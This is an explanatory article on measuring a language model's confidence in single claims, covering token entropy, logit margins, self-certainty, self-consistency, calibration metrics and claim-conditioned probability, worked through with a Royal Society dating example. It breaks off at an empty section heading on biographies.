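# Entropy, Logit Margins and Self-Consistency as Measures of a Language Model's Confidence in Single Claims

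## What does it mean for a model to be confident in a claim?

Confidence estimation assigns a language model's output a number that indicates how likely the output is to be correct. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so a reader cannot judge a statement's accuracy by its tone. With a usable number, a person can decide which statements to check, and software can withhold a doubtful answer or pass it to a human. Much of the earlier work scored whole answers, but many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. That passage contains many claims, which are statements that can each be true or false on their own. A high score for the final answer does not show that the steps before it are accurate, as Han, Li and colleagues point out in *Mind the Generation Process* (2025), so the claims need their own scores.

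Researchers mostly rely on three proxies for a model's confidence. A model builds its text from tokens, which are words, word parts and punctuation marks. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at one position. The logit margin is the difference between the raw scores of the two top-ranked tokens. Self-consistency means sampling several chains of reasoning for one question and taking the most common answer, and the share of samples that agree is the confidence score. The usual alternative is to ask the model how confident it is and use the number it writes.

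### From logits to a reasoning chain

A language model is a function, as Keeling and Street explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024): a sequence of tokens goes in, and a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary comes out. Just before that output, the network computes a logit for each token, a raw score that may be positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

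$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the tokens in the same order. The division makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the founding of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and Isaac Newton's election as its president. A correct chain of reasoning makes three claims: the Society was founded in 1660, Newton was elected in 1703, and the two events were 43 years apart. So far the model has written "The Royal Society was founded in" and is about to generate the next token. The logits and probabilities below are invented. Each entry counts as one token, although a real model might split a year into several.

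| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1660 | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1662 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| November | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| London | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the four logits are 5, 2, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The other columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the tokens, and a higher one narrows them.

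A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "1660". Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 about one run in five continues with "1662", the year of the Society's first royal charter. Some variants shorten the list first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With k set to 3, "London" drops out and the chance of "1660" rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

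The program appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. A reasoning chain is the series of steps a model writes this way before its final answer. Each step depends on the text before it. If the program samples "1662", a model that can subtract will then give a high probability to "41 years", which is wrong. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues warn in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2025) that the tokens following a wrong early token can all look highly probable.

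### Three quantities under one name

"Confidence" in a claim may mean the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the model writes the claim (sometimes called generation probability), or the estimate that the model gives when asked for one (its stated confidence).

A user wants to know how likely a claim is to be true in order to decide whether to rely on it or look it up. Entropy, logit margins and self-consistency instead measure which text the model tends to produce. Entropy and the margin are computed directly from the next-token probabilities, and self-consistency reflects how often the model writes the same answer across samples.

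In the Royal Society example, the token "1660" has a generation probability of 0.50, but this does not imply an even chance that the date is wrong. "November" and "London" together hold 0.30, and both can open a true sentence, since the founders met in London in November 1660. The only competing year is "1662", which a writer could defend by dating the Society from its charter. Generation probability also depends on temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 halves the probability of "1660" from 0.74 to 0.37 without changing the model's learned weights or the history of the Society. Keeling and Street take this as a reason to doubt that the spread of sampled answers reveals what a model believes, if it believes anything. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to use the training temperature, typically 1, and sample from the full list of tokens. Even then, they find no good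 explanation of why the spread should reveal belief.

One might try to measure a model's confidence in a claim by asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Was the Royal Society founded in 1660?", and reading the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street examine this method using a question about a film director. Because "Yes" is only one way to agree, they add the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, so they divide by the total for all affirmations and denials. That still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express a real attitude to the claim, and they see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities. The method runs into these problems because the model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to the propositions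 that can be true or false.

A further objection is that generation probabilities depend on what a model has learned to do. Wagner and Abend, in the position paper *Express Your Doubts* (2025), imagine a coin biased towards heads. Say it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will write "heads" as often as the texts it has seen do, and people may report heads more often than it occurs. A model that aims to predict the next toss correctly should write "heads" every time, with a generation probability of 1, because that makes the fewest errors. The reply 0.6 is accurate only when the question asks for the probability itself. On this view, researchers make a category error when they call models overconfident because the models' generation probabilities exceed their rate of correct answers, since a good predictor should concentrate its probability on its best guess.

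The argument is about ideal models, and Wagner and Abend concede that the stated probabilities they prefer are often poorly calibrated in practice. The argument is a reason not to read a generation probability of 0.50 as a 50% chance that the claim is true. But claims with a higher generation probability may still be true more often than claims with a lower one, which would be enough to make it a useful proxy.

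Some definitions of confidence concern the final answer rather than a single claim. Han and colleagues define confidence as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from the text written so far. They estimate it by having the model finish a partial text many times and counting the correct endings. For the Royal Society chain, this would be the probability of reaching 43. But a chain can reach 43 with both dates wrong, for example by dating the founding to 1662 and the election to 1705.

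### Calibration and discrimination

The founding either took place in 1660 or did not, so nobody can check a score of 0.70 against that claim alone. Checking such scores requires many claims already known to be true or false, and there are two ways to do it.

Calibration is the match between scores and the observed share of correct claims. Suppose that a method scores 100 claims. It gives 0.90 to 60 of them, of which 48 are true, and 0.60 to the other 40, of which 20 are true. The first group is right 80% of the time and the second 50%, so each score is 10 points too high. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the claims into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

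$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

For the 100 claims this gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10, where 0 would be perfect calibration. A method whose scores were all 10 points too low would get the same result, because the formula discards the sign of each gap. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

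Discrimination is a score's ability to rank correct items above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 100 claims include 68 true and 32 false ones, which makes 2,176 pairs. The true claim has the higher score in 960 pairs and the same score in 976. With ties counted as half a win, the AUROC is 1,448 divided by 2,176, or about 0.67.

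A score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If all 100 claims get the score 0.68, which is their overall accuracy, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is only 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about constant scores. If every true claim instead gets 0.99 and every false one 0.98, the ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But the ECE is about 0.31 with ten bins of equal width, and a user who took the scores at face value would accept all 32 false claims.

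Entropy and margins are not probabilities, so they have no ECE until someone converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) converts the log-probability of a whole answer by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest, using the range found in its own test set. The resulting ECE depends partly on that conversion. Agreement already lies between 0 and 1, but with five samples it can only be a multiple of 0.2. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because of these coarse steps and because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

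### Asking the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a preprint from the AI developer Anthropic, provided early evidence that a model's probabilities can carry information about truth. It tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. The format mattered a great deal. A letter is a single token with no paraphrases, whereas "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of one answer between two wordings. Replacing an option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

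They then applied the method to the models' own answers. The model first answered an open question. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false, with those two words as lettered options. They called the probability of the letter for "true" P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on short-answer tasks, but less on tasks with long answers, such as programming.

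In a third experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a task of predicting the last word of a passage. These results come from one company's 2022 models. The best calibration also depended on lettered answer options, which remove the choice of wording, and a claim in the middle of a reasoning chain has no such options.

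Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is simpler, but the number can be nearly uninformative. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for its confidence on 988 school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were right. The AUROC was 0.548, so stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Using the probability of the generated answer instead gave an AUROC of 0.838 on 500 problems from the same collection. Shorinwa and colleagues report that stated values across the literature fall mainly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

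The stated confidence of larger reasoning models tracks their accuracy more closely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.48 for the other models it tested. Overconfidence still grew as the tasks became harder.

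A model's stated confidence also does not simply reflect its token probabilities. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on average, the confidence a model stated on each question was only weakly associated with the confidence computed from its logits. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. This activity helped to predict the model's stated confidence even after controlling for a separate calibrated score, and the reverse also held, which suggests that each figure captures a different part of what the network computes. The same activity separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

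Studies that compare a model's stated confidence with token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers disagree about which signal is better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), part of this disagreement may come from how the comparison is set up, which can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical.

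## What do token entropy and the logit margin measure?

Token entropy and the logit margin each reduce a model's next-token probabilities, often 100,000 or more at each position, to one number, as do two related measures, the maximum probability and self-certainty. All four describe how strongly the model favours some continuations over others before the decoding rule picks one. They are properties of the position and don't depend on which token is picked there, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out for entropy. In the Royal Society example, the entropy after "The Royal Society was founded in" is the same whether the program then samples "1660", "1662" or "London".

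### Four formulas

The maximum probability, written $p_{(1)}$, is the probability of the top-ranked token. In the example, that token is "1660" and its probability is 0.50. The maximum probability does not depend on how the remaining 0.50 is divided among the other tokens.

The logit margin compares the top token with the runner-up. If $x_{(1)}$ and $x_{(2)}$ are the two largest logits, then at a temperature of 1

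$$m = x_{(1)} - x_{(2)} = \ln\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}}$$

The two forms are equal because softmax divides every exponential by the same sum. That sum cancels in the ratio of the top two probabilities, leaving $e^{x_{(1)}-x_{(2)}}$, whose logarithm is the difference between the logits. For the Royal Society slot, the difference is 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92, which is also the logarithm of 0.50/0.20. A margin of 0 is a tie, 0.69 means the top token is twice as probable as the second, and 2.30 means it is ten times as probable. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

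Token entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

$-\ln p_k$ is small for a probable token and large for an improbable one. Entropy is the average of this quantity, with each token weighted by its own probability. It is zero when one token holds all the probability and highest when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. That maximum is $\ln V$, or 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens. The four tokens in the example contribute 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.22 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives about 3.4, so the distribution is as spread out as an even choice among 3.4 tokens. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats.

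Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For one position it is

$$s = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} \ln\,(V p_k)$$

and the self-certainty of a response is the average of $s$ over all its positions. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit. If the four tokens in the example made up the entire vocabulary, $s$ would be 0.17.

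A Kullback–Leibler divergence changes when the two distributions trade places. Measured in the opposite direction, the divergence would be $\ln V - H$, which ranks positions exactly as entropy does. Self-certainty differs from entropy because it gives every token the same weight, including the tens of thousands that the model would almost never write. Substituting the softmax formula makes this visible:

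$$s = \ln\sum_k e^{x_k} - \bar{x} - \ln V$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average logit. When one token dominates, the first term is close to the top logit, so self-certainty is roughly the height of the top logit above the average one, less a constant. Suppose that 100,000 implausible tokens each have a probability of one in a billion, and that this falls to one in ten billion. Entropy drops by about 0.002 nats, while self-certainty rises by about 2.3.

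Kang and colleagues tested whether this helps to choose among complete answers. They sampled 64 answers per question from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a mathematics benchmark released after the model, and used each measure to select the most confident answer. Self-certainty was the only measure whose accuracy kept improving as the pool grew to 32 and 64 answers. Entropy and the others levelled off or declined after 16, and they tended to give longer answers higher confidence. On MATH, a set of competition problems, selecting from 64 samples by self-certainty gave a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a simple majority vote. These preprint results concern whole answers, so they don't show whether the improbable tokens carry any information about a single claim.

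### The effect of temperature

The table gives all four measures for the Royal Society slot at three temperatures, again with a vocabulary of only four tokens for self-certainty.

| Measure | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Logit margin (log of the probability ratio) | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Self-certainty | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

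Softmax divides every logit by the temperature $T$, which also divides the margin by $T$, so halving the temperature doubles every margin. This doesn't change how positions rank by margin, so any AUROC computed from margins at single positions stays the same.

Temperature does not scale the other measures by a fixed factor. As the temperature approaches zero, the maximum probability approaches 1 and entropy approaches zero, unless the top two tokens are tied, while self-certainty grows without limit. At very high temperatures the distribution becomes uniform, with entropy at $\ln V$ and self-certainty at zero. How fast these measures change between the extremes depends on all the logits at a position, so changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of two positions.

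Shortening the list of tokens also changes some of the scores. Top-k sampling with k = 3 lowers the entropy of the slot from 1.22 to about 1.0 nats. The margin stays at 0.92 because both leading tokens remain on the list and rescaling does not affect their ratio. Self-certainty becomes infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability. A program can avoid these problems by sampling with any settings and computing the scores from the original logits. Entropy values from two studies are comparable only if they were computed at the same temperature and from the same list of tokens.

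### Equal top probability, opposite rankings

Two invented distributions show how far the measures can diverge. Distribution A gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Distribution B gives one token a probability of 0.50 and fifty others 0.01 each.

| Measure | A at T = 1 | B at T = 1 | A at T = 0.5 | B at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
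| Logit margin | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 7.82 |
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.74 | 2.65 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

At a temperature of 1, the maximum probability does not distinguish A from B. The margin indicates much higher confidence for B, because B's top token is 50 times as probable as any other, while A's top two tokens are almost tied. But A has the lower entropy, which indicates higher confidence: its entropy equals that of an even choice among about two tokens, compared with about 14 for B.

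At a temperature of 0.5 the disagreement disappears, and B has the lower entropy and the higher maximum probability as well as the larger margin. This temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results, which nearly eliminates B's fifty small probabilities. A's two leading tokens are nearly equal, so squaring barely separates them. At a temperature of 2 the maximum probability falls instead, to 0.12 for B but only to 0.47 for A.

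This kind of conflict needs at least three tokens. When only two tokens have any probability, the margin determines both probabilities and therefore the entropy, so all the measures rank positions alike. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a top probability of 0.50 is compatible with a wide range of entropies and margins. The entropy is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when one other token has the remaining half, and the margin is then 0. The entropy is highest, at 6.45 nats, when the 99,999 other tokens share that half equally, and the margin is then 11.5.

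Whether entropy or the margin is more useful for checking a claim depends on what the competing tokens mean. If each token in A and B is a different founding year, the model gives half its probability in both cases to years other than the most likely one, and the large margin in B does not reflect this. If the fifty small entries in B are instead other ways of opening a sentence that would give the same year, the entropy of 2.65 nats overstates the uncertainty about the date, and the large margin is the better guide. Neither formula takes meaning into account, so B has the same entropy and margin in both situations.

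### Wording and token boundaries

The Royal Society slot contains both kinds of rival: another date ("1662") and two other wordings ("November" and "London"). Keeping only the two years and rescaling their probabilities gives 0.71 and 0.29, with an entropy of 0.60 nats. This is about half the original 1.22 nats, so by this simple comparison about half of the spread comes from differences in phrasing.

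The exact share is larger because the model writes a year at this point only 70% of the time. Uncertainty about which year therefore contributes 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 nats. The other 0.80 nats, about two thirds of the total, come from the choice between a year, "November" and "London".

Phrasing also affects the margin. In the example, "1662" and "November" tie for second place at 0.20, so the margin of 0.92 is the lead over both a rival date and a rival wording. If "November" had 0.21 and "1662" had 0.19, the margin would be 0.87 and would compare a year with a month. A user who saw only the number would not know that it no longer measured doubt about the date.

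Token boundaries also affect both measures. Suppose the model splits years into two tokens, so that "1660" becomes "16" and "60". At the first position, "16" has a probability of 0.70, because both 1660 and 1662 start with it. The entropy is 0.80 nats and the margin is 1.25, but neither reflects any doubt about the date. At the next position, the model chooses between "60" and "62", with an entropy of 0.60 nats and a margin of 0.92. The probabilities of the complete years are unchanged, but the doubt about the date appears one token later. A claim usually covers several tokens, so its score also depends on how one combines the token scores.

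### Forking tokens

In a reasoning chain, much of the entropy appears where the text could take several directions. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, measured this on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. They had it answer problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at temperature 1, and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions.

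About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which means the top token held at least 99% of the probability. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is close to that of an even choice between two tokens (0.69 nats). Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume". These words connect one part of the reasoning with the next or introduce an assumption. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because different choices there lead the reasoning down different paths.

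They then varied the temperature separately for positions above and below the 0.672 threshold and scored the model's final answers. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced the scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much higher scores than raising it at the other positions, where high temperatures could turn the output into nonsense.

High entropy at a fork therefore does not indicate an error. A model may be able to solve a problem by factoring or by a general formula. Before it chooses, it spreads its probability over words that begin either solution, and it has not yet made a claim that could be false. The experiment measured final answers rather than the truth of individual statements, so it does not show how often high entropy inside a claim marks an error. Its results also make average entropy over a whole reasoning chain hard to interpret. Entropy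 is near zero at half the positions, so the average depends heavily on the high-entropy minority, which includes many connecting words.

### Questions with random answers

Some prompts call for a random choice among valid answers. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten such tasks, including flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a playing card. They ran each task five times, then five more times with an added instruction such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

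For a fair six-sided die, each face should have a probability of 0.17 and the entropy should be 1.79 nats. GPT-4.1 answered "4" in all ten runs. When the prompt left out the word "fair", its average probability for that answer was 0.96 and the entropy was 0.19 nats. Including the word lowered the probability only to 0.92. DeepSeek-Chat also answered "4" every time, but its average probability rose from 0.30 to 0.59 when the prompt specified a fair die. When asked to draw a card uniformly at random, DeepSeek-Chat gave its choice an average probability of 0.994, against a correct value of 0.019.

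Every answer in the study was a possible outcome, and both models could describe the correct probabilities in follow-up conversations. The sample was small, but the mismatch was large on the simplest tasks. Low entropy here reflects a failure to follow the instruction. A model that simulated the die properly would have an entropy of 1.79 nats and a margin of zero. Read as confidence scores, those values would indicate serious doubt, although none of the model's answers could be wrong.

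Shorinwa and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing described, such as tomorrow's temperature, and more training data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Their example is the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini gave as 6 when the correct digit is 5. Both kinds can spread a model's probability over several tokens, and the entropy at one position does not separate them. The founding date of the Royal Society is a settled fact, so doubt about the year is epistemic. Doubt about whether to begin with "November" concerns only the wording, so it is neither kind.

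### Who can compute the measures

Anyone who runs a model with open weights (learned parameters that the public can download) can read all the logits and compute all four measures. They can also compute them for existing text, because one pass through the model yields the logits at every position.

Commercial interfaces that expose probabilities usually return only the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) of the chosen token and a limited number of alternatives. The margin needs only the top two, since it equals the highest log-probability minus the second-highest. Computing self-certainty requires log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

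Entropy computed from a shortened list of tokens is an estimate. Toney-Wails and Wails could retrieve the top 20 tokens at each position from both of their models. They treated all the remaining tokens as one and expected the resulting entropy to be slightly too low. The error is small when the top 20 hold nearly all the probability, but for distribution B this method would give 1.58 nats instead of 2.65.

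As of October 2026, access to log-probabilities differs between providers and even between models from one provider. DeepInfra, which hosts models, returns the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives. Google added a similar function for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, where developers set how many top candidates to return for each token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). But a user on Google's developer forum reported that the settings for a newer Google interface leave these options out (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

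OpenAI's newest reasoning models offer no such access. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, users can request log-probabilities or set the temperature and top-p only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not. Outside users therefore cannot compute entropy or margins for those last four models, even for the answer they can read.

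The reasoning itself is even less accessible. OpenAI's interface does not return the raw text that its models generate while reasoning, so outside users cannot identify or score the claims in it. DeepSeek's interface does return this text, but according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, it ignores the temperature setting during reasoning without returning an error. A researcher who sampled several chains in that mode at different temperature settings would therefore be sampling them all under identical conditions.

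## How are token scores turned into a score for one claim?

Entropy and the logit margin describe a single token position, but a claim such as "The Royal Society was founded in 1660" spans several. To score the claim, a program has to find its tokens and reduce their scores to one number. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, a peer-reviewed paper, do this in five steps:

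1. Split the generated text into single claims.
2. Match each claim to the tokens in the text that express it.
3. Score each of those tokens from the model's next-token probabilities.
4. Combine the token scores into one score for the claim.
5. Compare that score with a threshold chosen on separate, labelled data, and highlight the claim if it looks unreliable.

### Splitting the text and matching the tokens

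Suppose a model writes "The Royal Society, founded in 1660, elected Isaac Newton president in 1703." The sentence makes two claims, one about the founding and one about the election. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each generated text as a list of short statements. In a further prompt, they gave one statement with the original sentence and asked for the words that express it. For the founding claim, these would be "Royal Society", "founded" and "1660". "Royal Society" also belongs to the election claim. If only one of the two claims looks unreliable, the program does not highlight the words they share.

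The matching can fail. For one model, Vicuna 13B, about 5% of claims had no usable match because the matching model gave no answer or listed words that were not in the text. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out of their evaluation, but in practice such claims would have no score.

Splitting with a large model also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write out every claim again. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark accepted at the LREC 2026 conference, estimates that this takes at least as much computation as generating the original text. The split can also differ from one run to the next. *MUCH* instead uses fixed rules that start a new unit at each punctuation mark or function word (such as "the" or "in"), treating several in a row as one boundary. The rules need only 0.2% of the generation time, and every unit maps onto tokens. But the units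 are often smaller than claims. The rules would cut "The Royal Society was founded in 1660" into "The Royal Society", "was founded" and "in 1660", none of which can be true or false by itself.

### Combining the token scores

The simplest claim score is the product of the probabilities of the claim's tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get an uncertainty score, which they call maximum probability. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead. For a claim $C$ with $|C|$ tokens, where token $j$ has probability $p_j$, the two quantities are

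$$\text{product} = \prod_{j \in C} p_j \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \ln p_j\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 1, and higher values mean more doubt. The other common choices are the mean and the maximum of the token entropies.

These rules differ in how they treat long claims, as three invented claims show. In these claims, each doubtful token has a probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 1.22 nats, as in the Royal Society slot. Every other token has a probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.10 nats.

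| Measure | 2 tokens, one doubtful | 12 tokens, one doubtful | 40 tokens, none doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | 1.43 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Maximum entropy (nats) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.10 |

The product of the token probabilities penalises length. The 40-token claim scores lower than the two-token claim, although none of its tokens is seriously doubtful. Perplexity and mean entropy can make a long claim look too safe, because they average the doubtful token with the confident ones. By perplexity, the 12-token claim looks almost as safe as the claim with no doubtful token. Maximum entropy picks out the doubtful token however long the claim is. But adding tokens can raise it and never lower it, and a claim with two doubtful dates gets the same score as a claim with one.

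Experiments have not established a single best rule. In preliminary tests, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the maximum worked noticeably better for entropy than the average. Dentan and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean, the maximum, the geometric mean and the product, and the product did best. Both studies scored short passages. Over a long answer, the product of the token scores approaches zero whether or not the answer is correct, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports for scientific questions.

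### Three kinds of doubt

All these rules inherit a problem from the token scores, which count every alternative as doubt. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several words:

- **Which claim to make.** A biography could continue with the year a person graduated or with the subject they studied.
- **How to word it.** The model could write "art" or "painting" for the same subject.
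- **What the claim should say.** The model could name painting, acting or sculpture as the subject.

Uncertainty suggests a factual error only when it is about what the claim should say. In the Royal Society slot, "1662" reflects this kind of uncertainty because it gives a different founding year. "London" would start a statement about the place and "November" would add the month, so both reflect uncertainty about which information to give next. Uncertainty about wording could arise earlier in the sentence, where "founded" and "established" are both possible.

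Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is designed to keep only the doubt about content. It is the probability of the meaning the model expressed, given the text so far and the type of claim it is making. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\mathrm{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{meaning and claim type})}{P(\text{claim type})} = \frac{P(\text{meaning})}{P(\text{claim type})}$$

where all the probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The second step assumes that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. If the model writes that the Society began in 1660, it has necessarily made a claim about the year, so adding the claim type to the numerator changes nothing.

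To estimate the two probabilities, the program needs to know which alternatives share a meaning and which share only a claim type. Fadeeva and colleagues use a natural language inference model, a small classifier that takes two pieces of text and decides whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The program takes the ten most probable words at a position, including the chosen one, and puts each alternative in the chosen word's place. The inference model compares each new version with the original:

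- If the new version implies the original, the program treats the two as having the same meaning.
- If it contradicts the original, the program treats it as the same type of claim with different content.
- If it does neither, the program treats it as a different type of claim and ignores it.

With $E$ for the words in the "same meaning" group and $D$ for the contradicting words, the formula becomes

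$$\mathrm{CCP} = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E} p_k + \sum_{k \in D} p_k}$$

For the Royal Society slot, the sorting should look like this:

| Word | Probability | Relation to "1660" | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1660 | 0.50 | Same meaning | Numerator and denominator |
| 1662 | 0.20 | Contradiction | Denominator only |
| November | 0.20 | Unrelated | Left out |
| London | 0.10 | Unrelated | Left out |

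The CCP is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) = 0.71, compared with a raw probability of 0.50. When only one word contradicts the generated word, CCP depends only on the logit margin between the two, here 0.92, so it avoids the problem of a margin that compares a year with a month. It still depends on temperature. The same slot gives 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.61 at a temperature of 2.

The score for a claim is the product of the CCPs of its words, which Fadeeva and colleagues again subtract from 1 to express uncertainty. Function words count as 1. Suppose the model, one word earlier, gave "founded" a probability of 0.60, "established" 0.30 and "based" 0.10, and gave "Royal Society" a probability of 1. The inference model should group "founded" with "established" and exclude "based", so the word's CCP is 1. The claim then scores 1 × 0.71 = 0.71, whereas the product of the raw probabilities is 0.60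 × 0.50 = 0.30.

The limit of ten words can inflate the score. Suppose the chosen year has a probability of 0.50 and fifty other years have 0.01 each. The true CCP is 0.50, but a program that includes only nine of the other years calculates 0.50 / 0.59 = 0.85. Such cases may be rare, since Fadeeva and colleagues found no further improvement beyond eight words.

A wrong decision by the inference model also changes the score. If it labelled "1662" as unrelated, the CCP of the date would rise to 1, indicating no uncertainty. Fadeeva and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.66 when they gave the inference model the earlier words of the same claim, but 0.59 when they gave it everything earlier in the sentence. The extra context led it to label too many alternatives as having the same meaning.

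Evidence conflicts on how large the inference model must be. Fadeeva and colleagues found that one with 22 million parameters worked as well as one with 350 million. In *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), which proposes a faster method, CCP's performance score fell from about 0.77 with a large inference model to about 0.54 with a small one.

### Results on biographies

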